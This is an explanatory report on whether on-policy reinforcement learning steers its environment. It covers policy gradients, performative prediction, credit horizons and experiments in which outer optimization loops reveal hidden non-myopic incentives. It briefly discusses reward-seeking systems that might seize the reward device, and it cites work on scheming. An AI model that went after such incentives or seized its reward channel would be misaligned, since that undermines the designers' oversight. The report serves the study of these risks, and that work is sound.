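# Whether on-policy reinforcement-learning training steers its environment through the policy it updates

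## On-policy training and the claim that reward is not the optimization target

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves by trial and error. The program acts, a person or another program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used it to control robots, to play Go and the video game Dota, and to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns only from what the current version of the program has just done. The program's actions therefore affect its environment and also provide the data for its next update.

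Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a signal that changes a program, and that the changed program has no particular reason to seek the signal. Many people who study the dangers of advanced AI have instead expected that a sufficiently clever program trained on reward would pursue reward itself, and perhaps seize whatever device issues it. Turner's argument is mostly about the trained program. The training process is a larger system that repeatedly acts on the world and changes with the results, and it is less obvious how that system relates to reward.

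### One round of training

In an example much like Turner's own, a robot has to put rubbish in a bin. Each run starts with the robot at the door of a room and a wrapper on the floor. A person watches and presses a button that gives a reward of 1 if the wrapper lands in the bin; otherwise the reward is 0. The person then returns the wrapper to the floor and the robot to the door.

An episode is one run from start to reset. Its trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and its return is the total reward, which here can only be 1 or 0. Many set-ups discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives five steps after an action counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, when the algorithm evaluates that action. OpenAI's teaching text *Key Concepts in RL* gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and an endless sum of undiscounted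 rewards may not be finite.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The robot's policy is a neural network, and the network's parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Suppose only two choices matter. When the camera shows a wrapper, the robot picks it up with probability 0.3 and otherwise drives past. Once the robot is beside the bin with the wrapper in its gripper, it drops the wrapper in the bin with probability 0.5 and otherwise drops it on the floor. The expected return, meaning the average return over many episodes, is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A hundred episodes will produce about fifteen button presses.

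The learner is the update rule. It uses the hundred trajectories and their returns to estimate the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in that direction. This makes the actions in the fifteen successful episodes more probable in similar situations. Suppose the two probabilities rise to 0.35 and 0.56. Expected return is now just under 0.2, so the next hundred episodes will include about twenty presses. The mix of situations will also change. The robot will reach the bin with a wrapper in its gripper about thirty-five times instead of thirty, which provides more data on what to do there. The learner then uses these new episodes for the next update.

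This is on-policy because the learner discards the first hundred trajectories and works from new ones. An off-policy method could have kept using them, or learned from recordings of a person driving the robot by remote control. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes the main algorithms for training language models, including REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization), as on-policy because they update from recently generated samples. PPO fits the strict definition a little loosely, since it takes several steps on each batch of data, and by the last step the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the batch. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it limits how much the policy can gain from pushing that ratio far from 1.

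The cycle works the same way with a language model. The model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the model writes an answer. A second network, the reward model, scores the answer, and the learner adjusts the policy's parameters. Lambert notes that many implementations omit discounting and treat the entire answer as a single action, which makes each episode one step long.

### What "the agent" can mean

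In talk about reinforcement learning the word "agent" is everywhere, and in the rubbish example it could refer to at least three things.

It could mean the frozen policy, the network after the developers stop updating it. A frozen policy takes in camera images and outputs action probabilities, and pressing the button doesn't change it. In the standard set-up, the policy is also fixed between any two updates during training. It runs through its hundred episodes while the scores accumulate outside the network.

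"The agent" could also mean the learner alone, which takes in scored trajectories and outputs new parameters. The learner has no camera or arm, so it would have no trajectories to learn from if nobody ran the robot.

The word could instead mean the training loop, the learner and the policy taken as one system. The loop moves wrappers around and changes according to what happened to them.

Introductory texts mostly use "agent" for the whole training loop. In OpenAI's account, the agent acts on its environment, perceives a reward signal and has the goal of maximizing its cumulative reward. Of the three candidates, only the training loop fits this description, because only the loop both sends out actions and receives reward. But OpenAI also writes that people often substitute "policy" for "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward," because the policy is more or less the agent's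 brain. This applies a description of the loop to one of its parts, and nobody has argued that the description still holds there.

In a later post, *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner recommends the neutral word "policy" for the trained network and would keep "agent" for cases where there is specific reason to think the network plans or pursues goals. He leans towards the view that reinforcement learning ties a network's existing abilities together into something goal-directed, but he objects that people have taken this view from the field's vocabulary rather than from evidence. One consideration he lists, and rates as weak, is that in on-policy training a policy's behaviour affects its own future training data.

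### What Turner claims

The 2022 essay makes two claims under one title, and they differ in what they are about.

One is a prediction that networks trained by deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses large neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". To make this precise, Turner defines a reward optimizer as a policy that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The rubbish robot, for example, might have to choose between pressing the button itself, with the wrapper still on the floor, and binning the wrapper after someone has disconnected the button. A reward optimizer would press the button. The definition depends only on choices, so a policy can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get it. A robot that bins every wrapper and collects every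 available reward does not qualify on that record alone, because in ordinary episodes the task and the reward come together and it never has to choose between them.

Turner's other claim is that practitioners usually treat reward as a measure of how good various outcomes are, a kind of utility function, and that this is normally a mistake. Mechanically, he argues, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and in doing so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the network. On this view, pressing the button changes the robot's network rather than informing it of the value of a tidy room, so the designer should choose rewards for the changes they cause. Turner reports that he held the opposite view throughout his doctorate on reinforcement-learning theory.

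The essay's hedges limit what counts as evidence against it. Turner's prediction concerns what trained systems will *primarily* value, and he expects generally intelligent ones to have some weaker, secondary values around reward. He grants that reward can be an optimization target but denies that it is one in general. He has also revised the text several times. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, because it is not true in general, and replaced it with the wording about actions and situations. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", including PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free algorithms do not build a model of their environment and plan with it. The claim therefore now covers only the family of methods that trained the robot above. In the original text, Turner already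 conceded that the choice of algorithm might affect the prediction about trained policies, but he thought it should not affect the claim about the nature of reward, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute its updates.

### Optimized by reward, or optimizing for it

In a footnote, Turner credits part of the idea to an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, in which Mikulik (2019) argued that a thing can be optimized for a purpose without itself optimizing for that purpose. Designers have refined bottle caps heavily for keeping bottles shut, but a bottle cap pursues nothing. Evolution selected people for replicating, and people do have goals, but replication as such is rarely among them. Mikulik remarks that if it were, many more people would donate sperm and eggs.

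He offers a thought experiment about trained policies. Developers train a policy on mazes where the exit door is always red, and reward it for reaching the exit. Then they freeze the policy and put it in new mazes with blue exits and red objects scattered around. The policy might still find the exits, it might fail and walk into walls, or it might go competently to the red objects every time. Training rewarded the same thing in all three cases, so the reward does not determine what the policy's goal is, if it makes sense to say it has one.

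Mikulik also gives a mechanical reason. The policy chooses each action independently of the reward signal, and the learner uses the reward only between actions, to change the policy. He concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, since "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". This principle is too strong, because people do pursue things they have no direct access to, such as posthumous fame, but the description of the mechanism is right for the standard set-up. Ringer makes the same point in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), comparing reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do, rather than to giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. After enough generations, this breeding produces a dog that sits on command without any dog ever having been given a biscuit.

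These arguments are all about the policy. Mikulik says that by "the RL agent" he means the policy, because it makes the interesting decisions, and his maze test begins by freezing the policy, which removes the learner. The step about access also doesn't apply to the training loop, because the loop includes the learner, which receives the reward. Ringer's version still includes a breeder, who picks the dogs and ends up with a kennel full of dogs that sit. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly treats learning and acting as two optimization processes that separate only when training stops.

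### Whether the whole steers

The learner's only output is a revised set of parameters. These parameters determine how the robot's arm moves the wrappers, and where the wrappers end up determines the next scores and so the next revision. Each update therefore affects later updates by changing what happens in the room. This raises the question of whether the whole system steers the world towards reward or whether, as a deflationary reading has it, training only adjusts numbers until a score goes up and pursues nothing in the world.

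If the training loop does steer its environment through the policy, whether this contradicts Turner depends on which of his claims is at issue. His prediction is about trained policies, so a fact about the loop would bear on it only with a further argument that the policy comes to do what the loop does. Steering by the loop would more directly challenge his claim about the nature of reward, which originally ended by saying that reward is "not an optimization target at all". That wording seems to leave no room for a loop that steers towards reward. Turner has since replaced it with the narrower statement that reward does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI.

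In this report, a system steers its environment if it brings about outcomes in a way that would change if its actions led to different outcomes. This definition leaves open whether on-policy training steers. The idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve could, but it isn't steering the water, because it would stay as it was if the pipe were widened. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

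The test is fair only if the system has a chance to adapt. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a mouse lives in a row of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. When the experimenter makes the left-hand square the likely one, the change holds for every later trial, so the mouse can discover it by experience. For the rubbish robot, the person at the button could switch from rewarding wrappers in the bin to rewarding wrappers in a crate by the window, and keep to the new rule. A system that steers towards reward would come to use the crate, or a shelf if the person had picked that instead.

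That still leaves open which outcomes we mean. Dropping a wrapper in the bin brings a reward within the episode. It may also affect how tidy the room is the next day, how closely the person at the button is watching a week later, and what the next hundred trajectories contain. A system could steer some of these outcomes and affect the others without steering them. Which ones the training loop steers depends on what an update responds to.

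## How an update responds to what the policy causes

The environment can affect an update only through the batch of scored trajectories, and the derivation of the policy gradient shows how.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its return, and p_θ(τ) for the probability that the trajectory occurs when the policy has parameters θ. Expected return is then

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

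The sum runs over all possible trajectories. A trajectory that ends with the wrapper in the bin earns 1 whatever the parameters are, so a change in θ affects J only by making some trajectories more likely and others less:

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p_θ(τ) R(τ)

Here ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter. In this form the learner can't estimate the sum from experience, because the terms are no longer weighted by how often things happen. An identity from calculus repairs this. The derivative of log p is ∇p divided by p, so ∇p equals p times ∇log p, and

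∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)

This is again an average, so the learner can run the policy, compute R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) for each trajectory that occurs, and take the mean.

It still seems to need p_θ(τ), which depends on the physics of the room. But the probability of a trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting situation, multiplied at each step by the probability π_θ(a|s) that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and by the probability p(s′|s,a) that the environment then moves to situation s′. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

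log p_θ(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Only the middle part contains θ. The robot's parameters affect how likely it is to open its gripper, but they have no effect on where a wrapper falls once the gripper is open. The other two parts therefore have a derivative of zero and drop out, which leaves

∇J(θ) = the average over sampled trajectories of R(τ) Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)

The learner can compute every term in this expression because the returns are in the batch and it can differentiate the policy network directly. Lambert takes the same steps for language models, which is why the core of the training code is so short. It multiplies the log-probabilities of the words the model wrote by a number based on the score.

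We can check this with the rubbish robot, taking its probability of picking up the wrapper, 0.3, as the parameter. Once it has the wrapper it succeeds half the time, so the expected return is 0.5 times the pick-up probability and the correct derivative is 0.5. The learner gets the same figure by counting episodes. Each of the fifteen successful episodes includes a pick-up, for which the derivative of the log-probability is 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The other 85 episodes have a return of 0 and add nothing, so the mean over a hundred episodes is 15 × (1/0.3) / 100 = 0.5.

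Now suppose a bump in the floor shakes the wrapper out of the gripper one time in five. The hundred episodes produce about twelve button presses instead of fifteen, and the estimate falls to 0.4. This is also correct, because the chance of success after a pick-up is now 0.8 × 0.5. The learner has no representation of the bump or the floor, and it needs no model of the world because the sampled episodes already include the world's response.

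*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this family of methods as REINFORCE and suggested calling them "non-model-based". Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is proportional to that gradient when all parameters share one learning rate. This holds only on average, so an unlucky batch can move the parameters in the wrong direction. He also assumed that the environment generates inputs and rewards in the same way throughout. Otherwise, expected reward would depend on time and past events as well as on the parameters, and it would have no fixed gradient.

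In Williams's account, the network explores through the randomness of its output. This matters for the test in which the person at the button starts rewarding the robot for dropping wrappers in a crate by the window. The update can shift the robot towards the crate only if the robot sometimes drops a wrapper there. If the probability of that is practically zero, no sampled trajectory will contain the new reward, so the update can't respond to it.

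In practice, learners multiply each action's term by the reward that came after that action, since an action can't have caused earlier rewards. They also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward in the batch, which makes the estimates less noisy. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the gradient in a form that many later algorithms use:

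∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy is in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the expected later return after taking action a there. The formula has no term for how d changes with the parameters, which makes the gradient easy to estimate by sampling. The update still accounts for the policy's effect on which situations come up, because Q includes that effect. For example, picking up the wrapper matters only because the robot then reaches the bin with something to drop, so Q is 0.5 for picking up and 0 for driving past.

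### Retraining on data that predictions have changed

A system that keeps learning from fresh data need not respond in this way to its own effects. Supervised learning, in which developers fit a model to recorded examples, is one case. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges borrowers with a high predicted risk a high interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. They call such predictions performative because the predictions influence the outcomes they are about. When a model's data change, developers usually retrain it on recent data, deploy the new version and repeat.

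Two roles of the model need separate symbols here. In the notation of Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, the expected loss, or risk, is

E_θ[ℓ(Z;θ′)]

The bank deploys a model with parameters θ, which affects the data Z that it then observes, and ℓ(Z;θ′) is the loss that a possibly different model θ′ would have on those data. Retraining keeps θ fixed, finds the θ′ with the lowest expected loss, and deploys it as the new θ. It does not account for how Z would have differed under another θ.

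Perdomo and colleagues define two possible endpoints for such a process. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when every model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. Finding an optimal model requires varying θ and θ′ together. The full gradient therefore combines the ordinary supervised gradient, which comes from changing θ′, with a term that comes from changing θ and measures how the data respond. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, note that gradient-based retraining uses only the ordinary part.

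A biased coin from Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows the difference between the stable model and the optimal one. Suppose a coin would come up heads with probability 0.7 if left alone, and leans further towards heads the more confidently a model predicts heads. With one choice of numbers in their formula, the stable model predicts 0.75, which matches the coin's resulting probability of heads. The optimal model predicts about 0.83, and the coin comes up heads with probability about 0.77. The optimal model is overconfident but has a lower squared error, because its overconfidence makes the coin more predictable.

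### A forecast that calms its own outcome

A simpler example allows a direct comparison with the policy gradient. Each morning, a greenhouse posts a forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of how far that day's temperature will be from its target. The temperature is above the target as much as below it, so the actual deviation z averages 0. A higher forecast makes the staff check the vents more often, which reduces the variance of z to 1 − θ. The loss is the squared difference between z and θ.

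The average squared distance between z and any number is the variance of z plus the square of that number's distance from 0. The two-argument risk is therefore

E_θ[(Z − θ′)²] = 1 − θ + θ′²

Retraining treats 1 − θ as a fixed property of the data and minimizes θ′², so it sets the forecast to 0 whatever the greenhouse posted before. The forecast then stays at 0, where the risk is 1. If θ and θ′ move together, the risk is 1 − θ + θ², with slope 2θ − 1. The slope is zero at θ = 0.5, where the risk is 0.75. A forecast of 0.5 is wrong on average, which adds 0.25 to the risk, but it also halves the variance from 1 to 0.5. The −1 in the slope comes from the staff's response, which retraining leaves out.

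Now suppose a policy-gradient learner makes the forecasts. Each day's forecast is a random draw from a narrow bell curve centred on θ, the staff react to the number drawn, and the reward is minus the squared error at the end of the day. When θ is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 on days when the draw is 0.1, and 0.7 + 0.09 = 0.79 on days when it is 0.3. Higher draws score better, so the update raises θ. Averaged over the bell curve, the expected loss is 1 − θ + θ² plus the curve's constant variance, ignoring the small chance of a draw outside the range from 0 to 1. The slope is again 2θ − 1, so the learner follows the full gradient to 0.5.

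Both methods could use the same log of forecasts and temperatures. Because z averages 0 on every kind of day in the log, retraining would lower the forecast. The policy-gradient learner compares the scores of different forecasts, and each score includes the effect of what the staff did, provided z responds before the score is recorded. If the extra attention affected only the following day's temperature, a learner that credited each forecast with the same day's score would miss that effect.

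We can also use the greenhouse to test for steering by changing the outcomes that actions lead to. Suppose the variance is 1 − kθ, where k measures how strongly the staff react to the forecasts. The full gradient is then 2θ − k, and the policy-gradient learner settles at θ = k/2. This is 0.5 for an attentive staff with k = 1, 0.2 for k = 0.4, and 0 if nobody reads the forecasts. If the staff's habits change lastingly, the learner's forecasts will change with them. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0 in every case.

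Retraining sometimes does respond to its own influence. In the coin example, the stable prediction also moves when the coin becomes more responsive, because the new data have a different average and retraining follows the average. This might count as steering under a bare definition, but it is not steering towards low loss. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, the loss is θ times z, and z has an average of a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, the lowest expected loss is −0.125, at θ = −0.25. Retraining by small gradient steps, if it converges, settles where z averages zero, at θ = −0.5. The expected loss there is 0, the same as at θ = 0. If a₁ changes, retraining settles at a different θ, where the expected loss is again 0. Retraining by full minimization does even worse, and θ can jump between −1 and 1 indefinitely.

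### Responses to the policy as a whole

The policy-gradient learner in the greenhouse succeeds because the staff react to the particular forecast it draws each day. Suppose they ignore the daily forecast and set their routine by θ, which the greenhouse publishes once a month. With θ at 0.2, every day that month has a variance of 0.8. The expected loss is 0.81 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.89 for a forecast of 0.3. Lower draws now score better, and the learner drifts down to 0, just as retraining does. The published θ still reduces the temperature's variance, but equally for every draw, so comparing draws doesn't reveal this effect.

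This limit appears in the derivation where the environment's transition probabilities drop out. They drop out because the policy's parameters affect p(s′|s,a) only through the action. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study cases where this fails. For example, pedestrians may learn how a company's self-driving cars generally behave, and then step into the road more readily in front of any of them. The transition probabilities, and perhaps the rewards, then depend on the deployed policy as well as on what a particular car does, so their derivatives with respect to the parameters are no longer zero. Conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which the dynamics are fixed.

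An ordinary on-policy learner would still adapt to the bolder pedestrians, because it would meet them in its next batch, but its update would not account for the policy's role in making them bold. Chen and Huang describe earlier work on this problem as repeatedly solving a conventional reinforcement-learning problem with the current dynamics held fixed. That approach aims for a performatively stable policy, which can be worse than the best policy, and more retraining does not close the gap. Their own algorithm estimates the policy's effect on the environment by trying slightly different policies, letting the environment respond to each, and comparing the results. They prove that it reaches a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, provided that an added bonus for randomness is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity.

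Researchers who study performative prediction also need to try different models. A survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, finds that retraining is well understood. It converges to a stable model if the loss curves steeply enough and the data don't shift too much when the model changes. If the model influences the data only weakly, the stable model is also close to optimal, but there is no such guarantee when the influence is strong. To find an optimal model, researchers either deploy many models and compare them, or estimate how the data depend on the model and differentiate through that estimate. Most experiments add an invented response to real data. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models.

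The survey also describes a coverage problem. If one fixed model has made all the predictions, each kind of borrower has received only one prediction, and the records contain no evidence of what a different one would have done. A stochastic policy largely avoids this because it gives different answers in the same situation. This also makes the log-derivative identity easy to use in reinforcement learning, where it applies to the policy's own choices, whose probabilities the learner can calculate. Izzo and colleagues use the same identity, citing Williams, to estimate how the data respond to a model. But they apply it to the distribution of the world's data, so they have to assume a mathematical form for that distribution and estimate from earlier deployments how it shifts. A more recent method, in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026), also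 estimates the shift, by perturbing the model's parameters and observing how the data change.

Estimating the response by sampling adds noise. In an example where the data shift linearly with the model, Cyffers and colleagues compare an estimate that uses the log-derivative identity with one that uses knowledge of the shift itself. Both are right on average, but the variance of the first grows with the square of the number of dimensions, while the variance of the second does not grow. Subtracting the best possible baseline reduces the first estimate's variance, but the gap between the two still widens with the number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues likewise report that plain REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods that also learn to predict returns.

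Retraining can produce useful predictions even when those predictions strongly influence the outcome. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) models a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. Actual watch time in the model is α times the video's quality plus β times the prediction. If α is 1 and β is 3, the predictions grow without bound under plain retraining, since each round triples the effect of the previous predictions. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With a penalty weight of 6, the predictions converge to a quarter of the quality score, so they rank the videos by quality even though the prediction has three times the weight of quality in the formula. When outcomes depend on predictions in roughly this linear way, as the result assumes, penalized retraining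 recovers the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence. A reward for watch time would not restrict a policy-gradient learner to that part, because showing a video more prominently is one way to raise the reward.

*SPRINT* (2025) distinguishes the two fields similarly: reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward over trajectories that depend on the policy, while performative prediction looks for an equilibrium between a model and its data. This fits most work on retraining, but the difference is in what researchers have chosen to compute. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be restated as a reinforcement-learning problem, though doing so loses some of the structure that makes it tractable.

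### When the update is not a gradient

So far, the derivation has added up rewards without discounting them. Discounting changes the policy gradient in two ways. It reduces the weight of rewards that arrive long after an action, and it multiplies the weight of the action itself by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and t is the step at which the action occurs, because rewards are discounted from the start of the episode. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would count for less than one per cent of its full weight. Most implementations keep the discount on rewards and drop the one on actions.

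Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has the same structure as the rubbish robot example, with two choices in a row and a reward of 1 if both are right. Let p be the probability of picking up the wrapper, q the probability of dropping it in the bin, and γ = 0.9. The discounted objective is 0.9pq, so its slope is 0.9q for p and 0.9p for q. The common update uses 0.9q for p but p for q, because it doesn't discount the later action.

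No function has these slopes. If one did, its total change between two points would be the same by every route. But when the robot moves from p = 0.3 and q = 0.5 to p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, raising p first gives a total of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.085, while raising q first gives 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.084. The lack of such a function does little harm in this case, since the update still raises both probabilities and expected return rises with them.

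Nota and Thomas also construct a worst case for the common update. A policy with a single parameter has to use the same probabilities in every situation, and γ is 0, so the learner credits each action only with its immediate reward. At the first step, action A earns 1 and action B loses 1. At the second step, A loses 2 and B earns 2, but A then leads to a reward of 100 and B to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is best under the undiscounted objective, with a total of 99, and under the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward. But the common update gives both steps full weight, and B's advantage in immediate reward at the second step is twice A's at the first. The policy therefore moves towards always choosing B, which is the worst possible policy under both objectives.

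This update is common. Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, and found that all eight leave out the explicit discount on actions. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission, and two misstated what their update was the gradient of. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas limit the theorem to the plain on-policy update and say that applying it to a complete algorithm requires accounting for that algorithm's other modifications. They add that an update can improve an objective without being its gradient, and that these methods have worked well in practice for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted objective.

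The problem disappears when there is no discounting. It also disappears in one-step episodes, because the discount factor on the first action is 1 and omitting it changes nothing. Training language models from human feedback usually meets both conditions, so the basic policy-gradient update, before PPO's adjustments, climbs expected reward on average. For much of the reinforcement learning used in games and robotics, "training climbs an objective" is a useful approximation that can fail, and sometimes there is no objective that the updates climb.

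The update's response to consequences doesn't depend on such an objective. In Nota and Thomas's worst case, the learner ends up with a total of −99 because the loss of 100 comes one step too late for the update to credit it. The learner still responds correctly to every reward it does credit, and swapping the immediate rewards of A and B at the second step would make it move towards A instead.

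## Effects that arrive after the credited reward

Most learners credit an action only with rewards that arrive within a limited period after it, called the credit horizon. Training does not make an action more or less likely because of consequences beyond that horizon, however large they are. In Nota and Thomas's worst case, a large loss came one step too late to be counted.

Lowering the discount factor gradually shortens the horizon, and a factor of 0 leaves only the immediate reward. The end of an episode is a sharper limit because, in the usual set-up, an action gets no credit for rewards in later episodes, whatever the discount factor. The reset separately determines which physical effects of the action remain when the next episode begins.

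Resets are often incomplete. The person who trains the rubbish robot puts back the wrapper and the robot, but not the bin. Suppose that after dropping the wrapper in the bin, the robot could push the bin a little closer to the door, which would make success more likely in every later episode. By then the episode's only reward has come, so on average the updates neither encourage nor discourage the push. If the robot had to push the bin before dropping the wrapper, and this delayed the reward, discounting would lead the updates to make pushing less likely. In both cases, a robot that pushed the bin would earn more button presses over the whole of training.

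Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines an episode as a period of time such that training does not actively penalize a model for ignoring everything its actions cause after the period ends. He points out that people may call a game of chess an episode even when it doesn't fit this definition, for example if a learner credits the moves in one game with the result of the next.

### A forecast that pays off tomorrow

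The greenhouse example needs only one change to show the effect of a short horizon. The staff still check the vents more often after a high forecast, but their work now affects the next day's temperature. If today's forecast is x and yesterday's was y, today's variance is 1 − y and today's expected loss is

1 − y + x²

The learner credits each forecast with the same day's loss. Suppose θ starts at 0.5, the best value in the long run, and yesterday's forecast was also 0.5. Today's expected loss is 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66 if the draw is 0.4, and 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86 if it is 0.6. The lower draw has the lower loss, so the update lowers θ. The same is true at every positive θ, so θ drifts down to 0.

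The average loss is 0.75 at the start and 1 at θ = 0, leaving out, as before, the small constant that the random draws add. Each update improves the forecast given what the staff did yesterday, but it also makes the next day's temperature harder to predict. The learner moves steadily away from the better outcome, even though that outcome is available throughout.

The result changes if the learner also counts the next day's loss, with discount factor γ. Each forecast then gets credit for reducing that loss, so the slope becomes 2θ − γ and θ settles at γ/2, which is 0.45 when γ is 0.9. Episode length also affects θ. In two-day episodes without discounting, only the first forecast gets credit for lowering the next day's variance, so θ settles at 0.25. With ten-day episodes, it settles at 0.45. If every day is a separate episode, it goes to 0 even when γ is 1.

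To test for steering, we set today's variance to 1 − ky, where k again measures how strongly the staff react. The learner that credits only the same day's loss ends at 0 for every k. Its forecasts affect tomorrow's temperature, but it does not steer that temperature, because it would behave the same if the effect were twice as large or absent. The learner with the longer horizon settles at γk/2, which depends on k.

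### Playing against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners with short horizons ignore such delayed benefits. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a change can be harmless or useful. A collision alarm that works well will meet fewer imminent collisions, and the rubbish robot reaches the bin with a wrapper more often as it improves. The paper focuses on cases where designers don't want a system to improve its score this way, such as a news recommender that becomes more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

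They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner acts on. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so. In the delayed greenhouse, the incentive to post high forecasts is present but not revealed to a learner that credits only the same day's loss.

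One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a policy plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, without being able to observe what it did the step before. The rewards are:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated on the last step | 0 | ½ |
| Defected on the last step | −1 | −½ |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½, whatever the last move was, and raises the next reward by 1. A learner that discounts the next reward by γ should therefore favour cooperation if γ is above ½. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −½, so cooperation is better in the long run. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and counted a learner as failing if it mostly cooperated, since that would mean it had found an incentive that its designers meant to hide.

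Plain REINFORCE passed, and it almost never ended up cooperating. If p is the probability of cooperating, the long-run average reward is p/2 − ½, which rises with p. But the policy-gradient update weights each action only by the reward from the same step. The 1 earned by having cooperated previously is equally likely to be in that reward whichever action the policy draws now, so it averages out. This leaves only the ½ that cooperating subtracts from the current reward, so the learner follows a slope of −½ even though the slope of the long-run reward is +½.

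A second test, in supervised learning, resembles the delayed greenhouse. A model predicts two numbers that both average 0, so the best immediate prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. Ordinary gradient training again passed, because the model kept to the best immediate predictions.

### Outer loops with a longer horizon

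The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training as an outer optimizer. This method trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward function and the inner learners' discount factor of 0 stayed the same, yet large populations often learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and to predict more than 0.5 in the supervised test. Shorter intervals and larger populations made this more common.

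An outer loop can reveal the incentive because its horizon is longer than the inner loop's. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if it depends on crediting an action with the reward one step later.

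This can't explain why population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, when it compared learners on a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it exploited the correlation between cooperating now and having cooperated on the previous step, which raises the current reward. In a population of five cooperators, one that switches to defection earns the highest reward for a single step, and the procedure copies it. On the next step the original defector earns −½, the lowest reward in the population, which makes it hard for defection to spread.

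*Non-myopia stories*, a post on LessWrong, applies the first mechanism to an imaginary AI that earns reward for the stamps it collects each day. A hundred copies learn by gradient descent, and every 50 days an outer loop overwrites the 50 worst with the 50 best. The daily reward gives no credit for preparing for the next day's collection, but the outer loop favours copies that prepare. The post adds that engineers also form an outer loop when they compare training runs and keep the most successful settings. They choose among far fewer candidates, so it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to matter. In principle, a policy-gradient learner with one-step episodes can still be part of a larger process with a horizon of months.

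### Cooperation through a correlation

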